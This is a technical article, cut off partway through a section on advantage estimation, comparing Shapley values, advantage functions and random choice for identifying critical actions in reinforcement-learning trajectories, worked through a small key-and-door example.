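# Shapley values, advantages and random choice as ways to find the critical actions in a reinforcement-learning trajectory

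## Trajectories, returns and the question of which actions mattered

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns to make decisions by acting in an environment and collecting numerical rewards. The agent may play a video game, steer a robot arm or search the web for the answer to a question. It usually acts many times before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded, and the whole attempt then receives a single score. Understanding or improving the agent requires working out which of its actions produced that score. The critical actions are those whose replacement would have changed the score substantially. Shapley values, a tool from game theory, can be used to find them by averaging what an action adds to many combinations of the other actions. The advantage function compares an action with what the agent does on average in the same situation.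 Random choice selects actions without regard to their content, so it serves as the baseline that any other method has to beat.

### The decision process

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes a state, which describes its current situation, and takes an action. The environment then produces a reward and a new state. Both may be random, but their probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats this as a restriction on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future. If a door opens only for an agent with a key, the state must record whether the agent has the key.

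The agent's rule for choosing is its policy, π(a|s), the probability that it takes action a in state s. One run from a starting state to a terminal state is an episode, and the record of that run, s₁, a₁, r₁, s₂, a₂, r₂ and so on through T steps, is its trajectory. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the probability of a trajectory τ as a product over its steps, which in slightly condensed notation is

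p(τ) = p(s₁) × ∏ₜ π(aₜ|sₜ) p(sₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ)

At every step, one factor comes from the agent and one from the environment. A good result may therefore come partly from the agent's choices and partly from luck, and a single trajectory does not show how much each contributed.

The return is the sum of the rewards, usually with a discount on later ones. Counting from step t to the end of the episode,

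Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. When the length of the episode is fixed and known, γ can simply be 1.

Two expected returns do most of the work in this field. The state value V(s) is the return that the agent can expect from state s if it follows its policy to the end. The action value Q(s,a) is the return that it can expect if it first takes action a in s and follows its policy only afterwards. In symbols,

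V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s] and Q(s,a) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a]

so that V is the average of Q over the actions the policy might take, V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a). *Finite Markov Decision Processes* illustrates values with golf, where each stroke costs one point. For a player who always putts, V is −1 on the green and −6 at the tee. The Q of using the driver at the tee is the score for one drive followed by putts, and a drive that reached the green would make it −2. Both quantities belong to a policy: a player who putts differently has different values at every point of the course.

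### One outcome, many actions

Suppose an episode of two hundred steps ends in success with a return of 1. That single number covers the whole episode, so it doesn't show which steps contributed to the success and which made no difference. Working this out is the credit-assignment problem. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) recounts that Marvin Minsky raised the problem in 1961, when he asked how to distribute the credit for a success among the many decisions behind it.

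Delayed rewards are part of the difficulty, and researchers often study them with a small task called Key-to-Door. In the version in *Decision Transformer* (2021), the agent starts in a room with a key, passes through an empty room and reaches a door, where it receives a reward only if it picked up the key. The learning method has to link the reward to picking up the key and ignore everything in between. In that test, a method that passes value estimates backwards step by step did poorly, while methods that work from the known outcomes of whole episodes learned successful policies. *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (2021) makes the task harder by adding rewards unrelated to the key in the middle phase.

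Chance makes it even harder to tell which actions mattered. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, isolate its effect with a task in which the agent's first action selects one of two branches. On one branch, the last action determines the reward. On the other, a fair coin determines it whatever the agent does. An episode on either branch can end with a return of 1, but the last action caused that return only on the branch without the coin.

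Many actions make hardly any difference. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the video game Pong. While the ball is far away, the paddle can move up or down because there is time to correct it, but when the ball is close, one wrong move loses the point. *Drowning in Routine* (Pernot and Retault, 2026) defines a state as routine if the return has the same probability distribution whichever of its possible actions the policy takes there, and critical otherwise. It defines the decision density ρ as the expected number of critical states in an episode divided by T. Pernot and Retault acknowledge that exactly routine states are rare outside constructed examples, so in practice the distinction is one of degree.

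In *CARL*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how much individual actions affect the final reward of a language-model agent that answers questions by searching the web. At each of 294 states from 70 tasks, they resampled the agent's action, let the agent finish with no further randomness in its choices, and recorded the standard deviation of the final reward. At more than half of the states, the reward hardly changed. At around 10%, the standard deviation exceeded 0.4, close to the maximum of 0.5 for a reward between 0 and 1. The differences between states are large, though the sample is small and comes from one kind of agent.

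Language-model agents can also produce long trajectories, which Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, puts at 10 to more than 100 turns. An action here is the model's complete response at one turn, and the state includes the conversation so far. In one software-engineering set-up, the agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. If such a run fails because of a wrong tool call at turn 3, a training method that assigns the final outcome to every turn penalises dozens of correct later actions as heavily as the mistake.

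### What critical actions are for

Grushin and colleagues describe an analyst who must search a history of thousands or even millions of steps to explain a failed episode, such as a lost game or a shipment that arrived twenty hours late. A short list of influential decisions makes the history readable, and the analyst can then apply other explanatory tools to each decision. The list also helps to explain a success or to show a user what an agent's performance depends on.

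Comparing runs is another way to diagnose a failure. *RMSWeb* (2026) takes a successful and a failed attempt at the same web task and searches backwards for the last point where the two agents were in comparable states but acted differently. The surrounding evidence must also match the type of failure that a language model assigned to the pair. This procedure produced about 4,500 examples, and training used only the decision from the successful attempt in each.

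Much of the recent interest is in training. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for language models, compares the return of an episode with the returns of other attempts at the same task and applies the resulting score to every action in the episode. Pernot and Retault show that at routine states this score adds noise but contributes nothing to the expected update. Under their assumptions, a method that scores each turn separately has a higher signal-to-noise ratio than the uniform method, by a factor that grows as 1/√ρ, where ρ is the share of critical states. Cutting ρ to a quarter therefore doubles this factor. They confirmed the scaling in an artificial environment over a fifty-fold range of ρ. The predicted gain is best read as an upper limit, because it assumes accurate value estimates, and errors in those estimates reduce it. On real search tasks, Shen and colleagues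 obtained higher accuracy than GRPO while updating the policy on 72% fewer actions. They selected the actions using the agent's uncertainty about what to do as a proxy, because resampling at every state would have taken too much computation.

The idea is older than language-model agents. Spielberg and Azaria (2019), in *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning*, compare it to a driving lesson in which the teacher tells the student to watch out near an obstacle without saying what to do. If the car then hits the obstacle, the student knows which moment to think back to. They define a state's criticality as how much the choice of action there affects the return, and their algorithm uses it to set how far ahead each learning update looks. On a branching road, the algorithm found the best route almost at once, whereas ordinary Q-learning needed about 7,000 episodes. But they set the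 criticality values by hand and designed the road to suit them, so the experiment shows how much knowing the critical states can help, but not how to find them.

Critical actions can also be used to test how fragile a learned policy is. The tester disturbs the agent at chosen moments and measures how far the return falls. Grushin and colleagues define the true criticality of a moment as the expected loss of reward when the agent takes n random actions in a row from that moment. They define the safety margin as the number of random actions the agent can take with high confidence that the loss will stay within a set tolerance. For one agent in the Atari game Beamrider, 47% of the losses fell within the lowest 5% of safety margins. They infer that supervising 5% of the decisions could prevent almost half of the losses. Losses did cluster where margins were small, but whether a supervisor would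 have prevented them depends on whether the supervisor had a better action to offer and enough time remained to take it.

### The key and the door

We can work out every measure by hand in a much smaller version of Key-to-Door. The episode has three steps. In the first, the agent takes a key or leaves it, each with probability 1/2. In the second, it makes a move that has no effect on the outcome, such as going to the left or right side of a corridor. In the third, it either tries to open a door or leaves it shut, again each with probability 1/2, and the door won't open without the key. The environment is deterministic and there is no discount. The return is 1 if the agent took the key and opened the door, and 0 otherwise.

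| Key | Door | Probability | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| taken | opened | 1/4 | 1 |
| taken | left shut | 1/4 | 0 |
| left | attempted | 1/4 | 0 |
| left | left shut | 1/4 | 0 |

The value of the starting state is therefore 1/4. In the recorded episode, the agent took the key, made its move in the corridor and opened the door, and received a return of 1. The corridor is a routine state by Pernot and Retault's definition. The door is also routine for an agent that left the key behind, so the importance of the last choice depends on the first.

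### Contribution, average quality and selection

Someone who asks which of these three actions mattered may want to know how much each contributed to this outcome. The episode is over, and the agent took the key and opened the door. The task is to divide the credit for the result among the actions the agent actually took.

An action's contribution to the recorded outcome is different from how good the action was on average. Average quality depends on every way the episode might have continued from the same state, including those in which the agent took the key and then left the door shut, regardless of how the recorded episode ended. An action can therefore be poor on average but contribute a lot to a good outcome, as when an agent bets on a long shot and wins. Pignatelli and colleagues describe a measure of credit in general as a function of a context, an action and a goal. The context for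 average quality is the state, while the context for contribution has to include the rest of the trajectory.

A high expected return doesn't prove that an action contributed to the outcome either. In one example, the first action alone decides whether the agent reaches the goal. Every later action on the successful path has the highest possible Q-value, but any other action in its place would have led to the same result.

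A third request is for a list of the k actions, out of T, that the analyst should read or the training method should update. A list needs only a ranking, so a measure can get the sizes of the scores wrong and still pick well. But the k actions with the highest individual scores may not form the best set of k. Suppose either of two keys would open the door, and the agent took both. Replacing one of these actions with leaving the key behind would change nothing, so a method that tests actions one at a time would miss both, although replacing the pair would turn success into failure. Some measures, including those of Shen and colleagues and of Spielberg and Azaria, score states instead of actions. They locate the moments when a choice has large consequences, but do not measure whether the agent chose well.

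Even a question about contribution has no definite answer until one chooses a reference action and a rule for what the agent does afterwards. Zhang stresses that changing either choice defines a different quantity, and warns against grouping them all together as credit. In the example, one can replace taking the key with leaving it or with a new action sampled from the policy. Sampling is a milder test because the policy takes the key half of the time. One must also decide what happens at the door. In the recorded episode the agent opened it with the key, so a simulated episode without the key reaches the door in a state that the recorded one never visited. Either the agent repeats its recorded action there, or the policy chooses a new one.

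## Treating the actions of a trajectory as players in a game

One way to measure what the key was worth is to replace the key action in the recorded episode. Another is to measure what the key adds for an agent whose action at the door is not yet fixed, which may give a different result. The Shapley value averages over all such comparisons. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members when the amount each member adds depends on who is already there.

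*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates the Shapley value with a parliament of 100 seats. Parties A and B hold 49 seats each, party C holds 2, and a vote needs a simple majority. No party can pass a motion alone, but any two can. All three parties have a Shapley value of 1/3, even though C has far fewer seats, because C turns a losing group into a winning one as often as A or B does.

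### The formula in two forms

A cooperative game consists of a set N of players and a function v that assigns a number v(S) to every subset, or coalition, S of N. Here the players are the T actions of one recorded trajectory. The agent keeps the actions in S as recorded, and a replacement rule supplies the others. The coalition value v(S) is the expected return of the resulting episode. In a deterministic environment, v(N) is the recorded return. The value of the empty coalition, v(∅), is the expected return when the replacement rule supplies every action.

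The marginal contribution of action t to a coalition is v(S ∪ {t}) − v(S), the change in expected return when the agent keeps t as well. Now add the actions one at a time, in some order, until the whole trajectory is back in place. The Shapley value is the marginal contribution of t averaged over all T! orders:

φₜ = (1/T!) × Σ_π [v(P_π(t) ∪ {t}) − v(P_π(t))]

where P_π(t) is the set of actions that come before t in the order π. These orders need not follow time, so the door may enter before the key. Many of them put the same set of actions before t, and grouping them gives the subset form:

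φₜ = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{t}} [|S|! (T − |S| − 1)! / T!] × [v(S ∪ {t}) − v(S)]

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S precede t. There are |S|! ways to order the members of S before t and (T − |S| − 1)! ways to order the remaining actions after it. With three actions, the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each single action and 1/3 for the pair. For any T, every coalition size has the same total weight, 1/T.

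Li and colleagues apply this formula to the actions of an agent. They define the coalition as the set of replaced actions and its value as the resulting loss of return. This gives the same scores, since it only reverses the order in which the actions enter. In *SPRM*, Bao, Ip and colleagues (2026) start from the same formula to score the reasoning steps in a language model's solution.

### Four axioms

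The usual argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only scoring rule with four properties.

Efficiency requires the scores to add up to v(N) − v(∅). In textbook games v(∅) is often zero, but here it may not be, because an agent may succeed even when the replacement rule supplies every action. The scores of a trajectory therefore divide the difference between the recorded return and the return when every action is replaced. If the two returns are equal, the scores add up to zero, however high the recorded return was.

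Symmetry requires equal scores for two actions that add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them. An action gets no extra credit for being close to the reward. Bao and colleagues object that reasoning steps build on one another and cannot swap places, so symmetry cannot apply to them literally. Their objection leads to variants that allow only some orderings of the actions.

An action is a null player if it adds nothing to any coalition, and its score must then be zero. Picking up a spare key is not a null player, because it adds something when the agent lacks the first key, even though it adds nothing when the agent already has it.

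Linearity applies to returns with several parts. If the return is 1 for success minus a tenth of the energy used, each action's score must equal its score for success minus a tenth of its score for energy. An analyst can therefore score the parts separately and combine them.

### Scoring the key and the door

In the three-step example, a resampled choice at the key or the door matches the recorded one half of the time. Keeping or replacing the corridor move never changes the expected return, so four coalitions are enough:

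| Actions kept | v, others resampled from the policy | v, others replaced by a null action |
|---|---|---|
| neither key nor door | 1/4 | 0 |
| key | 1/2 | 0 |
| door | 1/2 | 0 |
| key and door | 1 | 1 |

Using the column with resampling, the key enters before the door in three of the six orders and raises the expected return from 1/4 to 1/2, a contribution of 1/4. In the other three orders, it enters after the door and raises the expected return from 1/2 to 1, a contribution of 1/2. The average is 3/8. The same calculation gives 3/8 for the door, and the corridor move, a null player, gets 0. The scores add up to 3/4, which is the recorded return of 1 minus the 1/4 that the policy obtains on average.

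In the third row, the agent may reach the door without the key, a state that the recorded episode never visited. The return is then 0 whether the agent repeats its recorded action or makes a new choice. In other environments, these two rules can give different coalition values.

The method also works on failures. Suppose the agent took the key but left the door shut, for a return of 0. With resampling, v is 1/4 for the empty coalition, 1/2 if the agent keeps only the key action, and 0 if it keeps the action of leaving the door shut, with or without the key action. Taking the key then has a Shapley value of +1/8, and leaving the door shut has −3/8. These sum to −1/4, the difference between the return of 0 and the policy's average return of 1/4. Taking the key gets positive credit even though the episode failed. A method that assigns the final outcome to every step could not show this.

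### What takes the place of an action

If the replacement is a null action, so that the agent leaves the key or leaves the door shut, the agent succeeds only when it both takes the key and opens the door. The scores become 1/2, 0 and 1/2, which add up to 1. The recorded episode is the same, but the totals differ because the policy sometimes succeeds by itself, while an agent that does nothing never does.

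Replacing actions with a null action fails to detect omissions. In the failed episode, leaving the door shut is already the null action, so replacing it changes nothing. Every coalition is then worth 0, and no action receives any blame. Many environments also lack a neutral action. For a car on a motorway, for example, doing nothing has consequences.

Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021), in *Collective eXplainable AI*, measured how much the choice matters when the players are agents on a team. They replaced an absent agent's actions with inaction, random actions or actions borrowed from a teammate. In Harvest, a game in which the agents gather apples without stripping the trees, scores under inaction and borrowed actions differed by 73.1 reward units on average, when the whole team earned about 450. The gap between random and borrowed actions was only 20.5.

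Heuillet and colleagues prefer inaction because, they argue, random movers disrupt the game, for example by killing trees, and this lowers the scores. That explanation seems inconsistent with efficiency, which requires the scores to sum to v(N) − v(∅). Substitutes that do damage would reduce v(∅) and so increase the total. Random movers probably lower the scores because they pick some apples by luck, which raises v(∅), while idle agents pick none.

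Li and colleagues show the same sensitivity for single actions. They scored an optimal 13-step run through a 5×5 grid in which the agent picks up a key, unlocks a door and reaches a goal. When they replaced actions with uniformly random ones, the scores were nearly equal, except that they declined after the door, where a random agent is increasingly likely to reach the goal by chance. They then drew replacements from a navigator that follows the shortest path and ignores walls. The navigator makes the right moves beyond the door, so those moves scored about zero. The credit was split equally among picking up the key, unlocking the door and the moves in the first room that the navigator could not reproduce.

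The scores are nearly equal because v is close to zero for every coalition except the complete one. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that all players get the same share when v is exactly zero for those coalitions. If all T steps of a run are necessary and a random substitute almost never makes the right move, each action scores about 1/T. This divides the credit fairly but is of little use to an analyst who has to choose k actions to read.

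When Li and colleagues train agents, they draw replacement actions from the agent's own policy, which tests whether an action mattered compared with what the agent usually does in that situation. The drawback is that an action the agent always takes scores 0. Suppose the agent always takes the key but opens the door only half of the time. Resampling the first action just makes the agent take the key again, so the key scores 0 and the door scores 1/2. An engineer who wants to know what the agent's success depends on would probably want the key on the list of critical actions, but one looking for choices that training could reinforce might not.

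### When the coalition value only adds up rewards

The log of an episode already lists the reward at each step, so it is tempting to avoid simulation and define the value of a coalition as the sum of the rewards at its steps:

v(S) = Σ_{t∈S} rₜ

Adding action t to any coalition now raises the value by rₜ. The Shapley value is the average of these identical contributions, so each action's score is its own immediate reward, φₜ = rₜ. In the example the scores are 0, 0 and 1. The door action gets all the credit because the reward arrived at that step, and the key action gets none. The calculation satisfies all four axioms but only reproduces the rewards already recorded in the log.

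Kumar and colleagues derive the same result for a linear prediction model with independent inputs, where each input receives its own term in the sum. They count this in the method's favour, since the size of a term is what most people mean by its importance. A trajectory is different because its actions affect the outcome largely through what they make possible later. To capture that effect, a coalition's value must be calculated by rerunning the episode, or at least by predicting how it would have gone.

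*STAS* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) treats the return as a sum of per-step rewards, but avoids this problem by learning those rewards with a neural network that takes earlier states and actions into account. The network divides the credit across time, and Shapley values are then used to divide each step's reward among the agents of a team.

### Observed episodes and simulated ones

Another way to define v(S) is to average the returns of all logged episodes that contain the actions in S. Statisticians call this conditioning on S. With a simulator, the experimenter can instead intervene by forcing the agent to take the actions in S and letting the rest of the episode unfold. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of methods for explaining predictions, says that the choice of value function is often the most consequential one in this kind of scoring, and that conditioning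 and intervening give the same values only when the inputs are independent of each other.

An agent's actions are seldom independent. Suppose the agent in the example goes left in the corridor whenever it has the key and right whenever it does not. Logged episodes with a left turn then have an average return of 1/2, against 1/4 overall, although turning left has no effect on the return. Conditioning gives Shapley values of 1/6 for the key, 1/6 for the left turn and 5/12 for the door. Intervention gives 3/8, 0 and 3/8, as before, because forcing an agent without a key to turn left does not help it at the door.

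Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found this effect in a model that predicts the progress of diabetes. The model used only three of its ten inputs, but conditioning on the data also gave credit to the other seven. They also show that the scores even out when values hardly ever repeat. If no other logged episode shares even one action with the recorded one, which is likely when the actions are continuous motor commands, every non-empty coalition matches only the recorded episode. The first action to enter then gets the whole difference, so the scores are equal when averaged over all orders. Treating similar values as matches reduces the problem, but in the diabetes data the scores changed depending on how similar the values had to be.

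Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, conclude that dropping an input from a model should mean intervening on it. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) also measures contributions by intervening on inputs, and counts an input's indirect effects along with its direct ones. In trajectories, the indirect effects matter most. Picking up the key, for example, affects the outcome only by changing the state in which the agent reaches the door.

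Conditioning is still useful to an outside observer who wants early signs of success. The left turn is such a sign because it shows that the agent has the key. Kumar and colleagues describe a similar case in auditing, where an apparently harmless input stands in for one that the law forbids a model to use.

Intervention, however, creates combinations of inputs that never occur in the data. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model whose third input is always the product of the other two. Replacing the third input alone forces the model to make predictions about impossible cases. This is less of a problem with a real simulator, which can respond properly to any legal action, than with a learned substitute, which may not. Bao and colleagues train a network to predict from a complete solution whether the answer is correct, then measure how the prediction changes as the steps move from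 blank vectors to their actual content. They state that the intermediate inputs need not correspond to valid reasoning. Their scores divide up the network's prediction, so how well they explain the real outcome depends on how accurate the network is on such inputs.

### Replacing one action at a time

It takes less computation to replace one action at a time, keep all the others and record the loss. The loss from replacing action t, v(N) − v(N∖{t}), is the marginal contribution of t when it enters last, which is one of the comparisons that the Shapley value averages.

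With a null action as the replacement, the key and the door each score 1, because the episode fails if either is missing. The scores add up to 2, although the recorded return was only 1 higher than the return from doing nothing. With resampling, each scores 1/2, and the scores add up to 1 instead of 3/4. The excess grows with the length of the chain. If T steps are all necessary and doing nothing always fails, the null-action scores add up to T.

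This does no harm in this example if the scores are only used to list critical actions, since the key and door actions still rank above the corridor move. But a training method that used the scores as rewards would assign twice the credit that the agent had earned.

Redundant actions cause the opposite error. In the earlier case of two interchangeable keys, with null actions as replacements, each key scores 0 and the door scores 1. These scores add up to the correct total, so a method can pass the efficiency test on one episode without dividing the credit sensibly. The Shapley value gives the door 2/3. It gives each key 1/6, because a key changes the outcome only if it enters after the door and before the other key.

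The better answer may not be 1/6. Kumar and colleagues cite the philosopher Peter Lipton's example of beetles that grow long wings at certain temperatures if they have either of two mutations. When a beetle has both mutations, people prefer to explain its long wings by the temperature, since neither mutation was necessary. By that standard, the action at the door deserves all the attention. But an analyst who reads only that action will not learn that the agent needed a key.

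A method described as Shapley-based does not always compute Shapley values. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) uses that description for its credit for teams of language-model agents, but it scores each worker by masking that worker alone and measuring the drop in reward, which is single-step replacement applied to agents. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) distinguishes the Shapley value from the effect of removing a single player, where the players are several attempts at the same problem. If two attempts follow the same line of reasoning, removing either one leaves the group's value unchanged, whereas the Shapley value divides the credit equally between them.

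### Other players

Several methods with similar names use players other than actions, so they address different questions. In SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), the players are features of a state, such as an agent's coordinates. A coalition is the set of features that the agent or an observer knows. Beechey and colleagues define separate coalition values for the agent's choice of action, its expected return and a prediction of that return. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) adds FastSVERL, which trains neural networks to estimate the Shapley values.

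*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) gives an example that shows why the three need separate treatment. In a small grid where the best move is always north, the vertical coordinate scores −0.5 in one state if v is the predicted return, because including the coordinate changes the prediction. If v is the return the agent achieves, the coordinate scores 0, because the agent goes north with or without information about its position.

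When the players are whole agents, a coalition consists of the team members that follow their learned policies. In *MACIE* (2025), the agents outside the coalition follow a baseline policy. Heuillet and colleagues conclude from their own version that Shapley values cannot explain a single episode or action, because random episodes are not comparable. Their objection holds for a score that averages many episodes with different starts. It is much weaker if a simulator can return to the recorded starting state and replay chosen actions, and weaker still if the replay also reuses the recorded chance events.

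*Action Shapley* (Ghosh and Dutta, 2026) scores training data rather than actions. It treats each data point as a player, for example a day of measurements from a computer with a given number of processors and amount of memory. The value of a set of points is the reward of an agent trained with a model of the environment learned from that set. Ghosh and Dutta assume the null-player, symmetry and linearity axioms but not efficiency, and their formula contains a free constant, so the scores need not add up to any particular total.

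### What the axioms guarantee

The axioms determine the scores completely once v is given. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) proves this with unanimity games, in which a group R earns 1 if all its members are present and 0 otherwise. Players outside R are null players and get 0. The members of R are interchangeable, so by symmetry and efficiency each gets 1/|R|. Every game is a weighted sum of unanimity games, so linearity determines its scores from theirs.

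The key-and-door game with resampling breaks down this way into a constant 1/4 from the replacements, 1/4 for the key alone, 1/4 for the door alone and 1/4 that requires both. The key's share is its own 1/4 plus half of the joint 1/4, which makes 3/8.

All four axioms are necessary for this result. The null-player axiom does not follow from the other three, although Beechey and colleagues (2025) remark that it does. For example, dividing v(N) − v(∅) equally among all actions satisfies efficiency, symmetry and linearity, but it would give the corridor move 1/4.

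Linearity has the weakest intuitive support. Kumar and colleagues quote a game-theory textbook's description of it as "not nearly so innocent" as the other axioms. Without linearity, a rule could give null players nothing and divide the total equally among the other players. In the key-and-door example, this rule gives the same scores as the Shapley value. But if one action independently added 0.9 to the return and another added 0.1, the rule would give them 0.5 each.

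None of this selects v. Each row of the following table satisfies all four axioms for the same three recorded actions, although the policies behind the last two rows differ from the original one:

| How v is defined | Key | Corridor | Door |
|---|---|---|---|
| simulation, others resampled from the policy | 3/8 | 0 | 3/8 |
| simulation, others replaced by a null action | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| sum of the recorded rewards | 0 | 0 | 1 |
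| simulation, resampling from a policy that always takes the key | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| average of logged episodes, with the turn depending on the key | 1/6 | 1/6 | 5/12 |

The last row satisfies the null-player axiom even though the corridor move has no effect on the door, because the axiom refers to v, and under conditioning the move changes v. Sundararajan and Najmi make this point about prediction models, where the axioms hold for the coalition value but may fail for the model that the user wants to understand. They conclude that having so many possible definitions of the coalition value makes the uniqueness result "meaningless". That is slightly too strong, since for a fixed v the theorem still rules out equal division and single-step replacement. But the theorem cannot justify the scores to someone who doubts the choice of v.

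Sundararajan and Najmi recommend that anyone who presents Shapley scores state which version they computed, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* endorses this. For a trajectory, this means stating the replacement rule, what a kept action does in an off-track state, and whether the returns come from logs, a simulator or a learned model.

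## The advantage function as a measure of an action's importance

Shapley values depend on the expected returns of many coalitions, including some in which the agent reaches the door without the key. The advantage function needs only two expected returns for each action. It keeps the recorded steps up to the state where the agent acted and leaves every later choice to the policy. In symbols,

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

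where Q(s,a) is the expected return once the agent has taken action a, and V(s) is the expected return before it has chosen. Since V(s) is the policy's own average of Q(s,a), the advantages in any state average to zero under the policy:

Σₐ π(a|s) A(s,a) = 0

The advantage is therefore positive for the best move in a nearly lost game and negative for a small mistake in a nearly won game.

In the key-and-door example, the agent starts with an expected return of 1/4. Taking the key raises it to 1/2, an advantage of 1/4. Either corridor move leaves it at 1/2, an advantage of 0. Opening the door raises it from 1/2 to 1, an advantage of 1/2. The advantages total 3/4, the same as the Shapley values with resampling, but those gave taking the key and opening the door 3/8 each. Opening the door now scores twice as much as taking the key because of the order of the two actions. When the agent took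 the key, it might still have left the door shut, but when it opened the door, it already had the key.

If the agent takes the key and then leaves the door shut, the advantages are 1/4, 0 and −1/2. They add up to −1/4, again the return minus the starting value.

### An action's effect on the expected return

In *Direct Advantage Estimation*, Pan, Gürtler and colleagues (2021) interpret the advantage as a causal effect. In statistics, the effect of a treatment is the difference between its outcome and that of another treatment. Pan and colleagues compare an action with what would normally have happened, which for an agent means the average over its policy. The effect of action a on the return G is then E[G | s, a] − E[G | s], which is the advantage.

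This reading requires the state to include everything that influences both the action and the return. The earlier agent's turn in the corridor depends on whether it has the key. Turning left has an advantage of 0 if the state includes whether the agent has the key, but appears to have an advantage of 1/4 if the state includes only the agent's position, because turning left coincides with having the key. Pan and colleagues restrict their claim to fully observable environments for this reason.

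Q alone is a poor measure of an action's importance. Suppose an agent passes through the same chain of states whatever it does, and in each state earns 1 for going up or 0 for going down. The Q of an early action includes the rewards the agent expects in all later states, so a ranking by Q would tend to favour early actions because more reward is still to come. The advantage of going up, by contrast, is 1 − π(up|s), which depends only on the policy in that state.

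Real tasks are rarely this simple. Pan and colleagues expect advantages to stay fairly stable as the policy changes where the agent's paths soon meet again, for example at a doorway, and to be unstable where each action leads to a separate branch. The key-and-door example is an unstable case because the key's value depends on how often the agent opens the door.

Direct Advantage Estimation (DAE) trains a network to assign a score to each action so that the scores along an episode account for as much of the variation in the return as possible. The scores in each state must average to zero under the policy. On a chain of 128 states with known advantages, the network learned them accurately, while the standard estimator remained noisy. DAE had a higher average game score during training than the standard estimator in all five games of MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, and in 32 of 49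 full Atari games, while the standard estimator did better in 10. The game results are indirect evidence that DAE can identify critical actions, because they show that the estimates are good enough to train on but do not test whether the critical actions receive the highest scores.

### Skill and luck

Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, use a lottery example to separate what an agent does from what happens to it. Two people buy tickets and one wins. In a fair lottery every set of numbers has the same expected prize, so the winner's choice has an advantage of 0, and the whole gain comes from the draw.

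Their decomposition extends this to an episode with many steps. It is simplest without a discount. Once the agent has taken action aₜ, the environment supplies a reward and a next state, which may be better or worse than the action gave reason to expect. Call the difference the chance term:

Bₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − Q(sₜ,aₜ)

Adding the advantage, Aₜ = Q(sₜ,aₜ) − V(sₜ), removes Q:

Aₜ + Bₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

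Now sum over the episode. Every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the value of the terminal state is 0, so only the starting value remains:

G − V(s₁) = Σₜ Aₜ + Σₜ Bₜ

Pan and Schölkopf call the first sum skill and the second luck. They describe Bₜ as the advantage of an imaginary second agent, nature, which chooses the next state. Like an ordinary advantage, it averages to zero over the choices nature might make. In a deterministic environment every Bₜ is 0, which is why the advantages in the key-and-door example account for the whole difference.

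Suppose the lock jams half the time. The starting value falls to 1/8, taking the key has an advantage of 1/8, and trying to open the door has an advantage of 1/4. If the lock works, the chance term is +1/2 and the sum is 7/8. If it jams, the chance term is −1/2 and the sum is −1/8. The two actions have the same advantages either way, so the agent gets no blame for the jammed lock.

The identity holds for any trajectory, no matter who or what chose the actions. An analyst can therefore use a current policy's values to score an attempt by a human or an older version of the agent. Pan and Schölkopf use the same property to train agents on episodes that other policies generated. In MinAtar, they compared a learning method that includes both the advantages and the chance terms with one that omits the chance terms and one that omits both. In the deterministic games, omitting the chance terms made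 no difference, as expected from the theory, but omitting the advantages as well lowered the scores considerably. In the games with randomness, omitting the chance terms lowered the scores, and omitting the advantages as well lowered them further.

Separating the two terms requires a model of what else might have happened after each action, and learning that model took a lot of computation. In *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pan and Schölkopf (2026) reduced the computation by predicting a compressed version of the next observation. They also extended the decomposition to agents that see only part of the state, by replacing the state with the history of observations, actions and rewards. On 47 Atari games, their agent matched Rainbow, an established method, with a tenth of the data.

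### Estimating the advantage

Outside small examples, Q and V are unknown. The usual approach is to train a network called a critic to predict V(s) from past episodes. One recorded step then gives an estimate,

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

known as the temporal-difference residual. With an exact critic, its average over possible next states is the advantage. On a single recorded step in a random environment, it contains the chance term as well.

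Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, reduce the dependence on the critic by looking further ahead. Their estimator, GAE, adds up later residuals with decreasing weights:

Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

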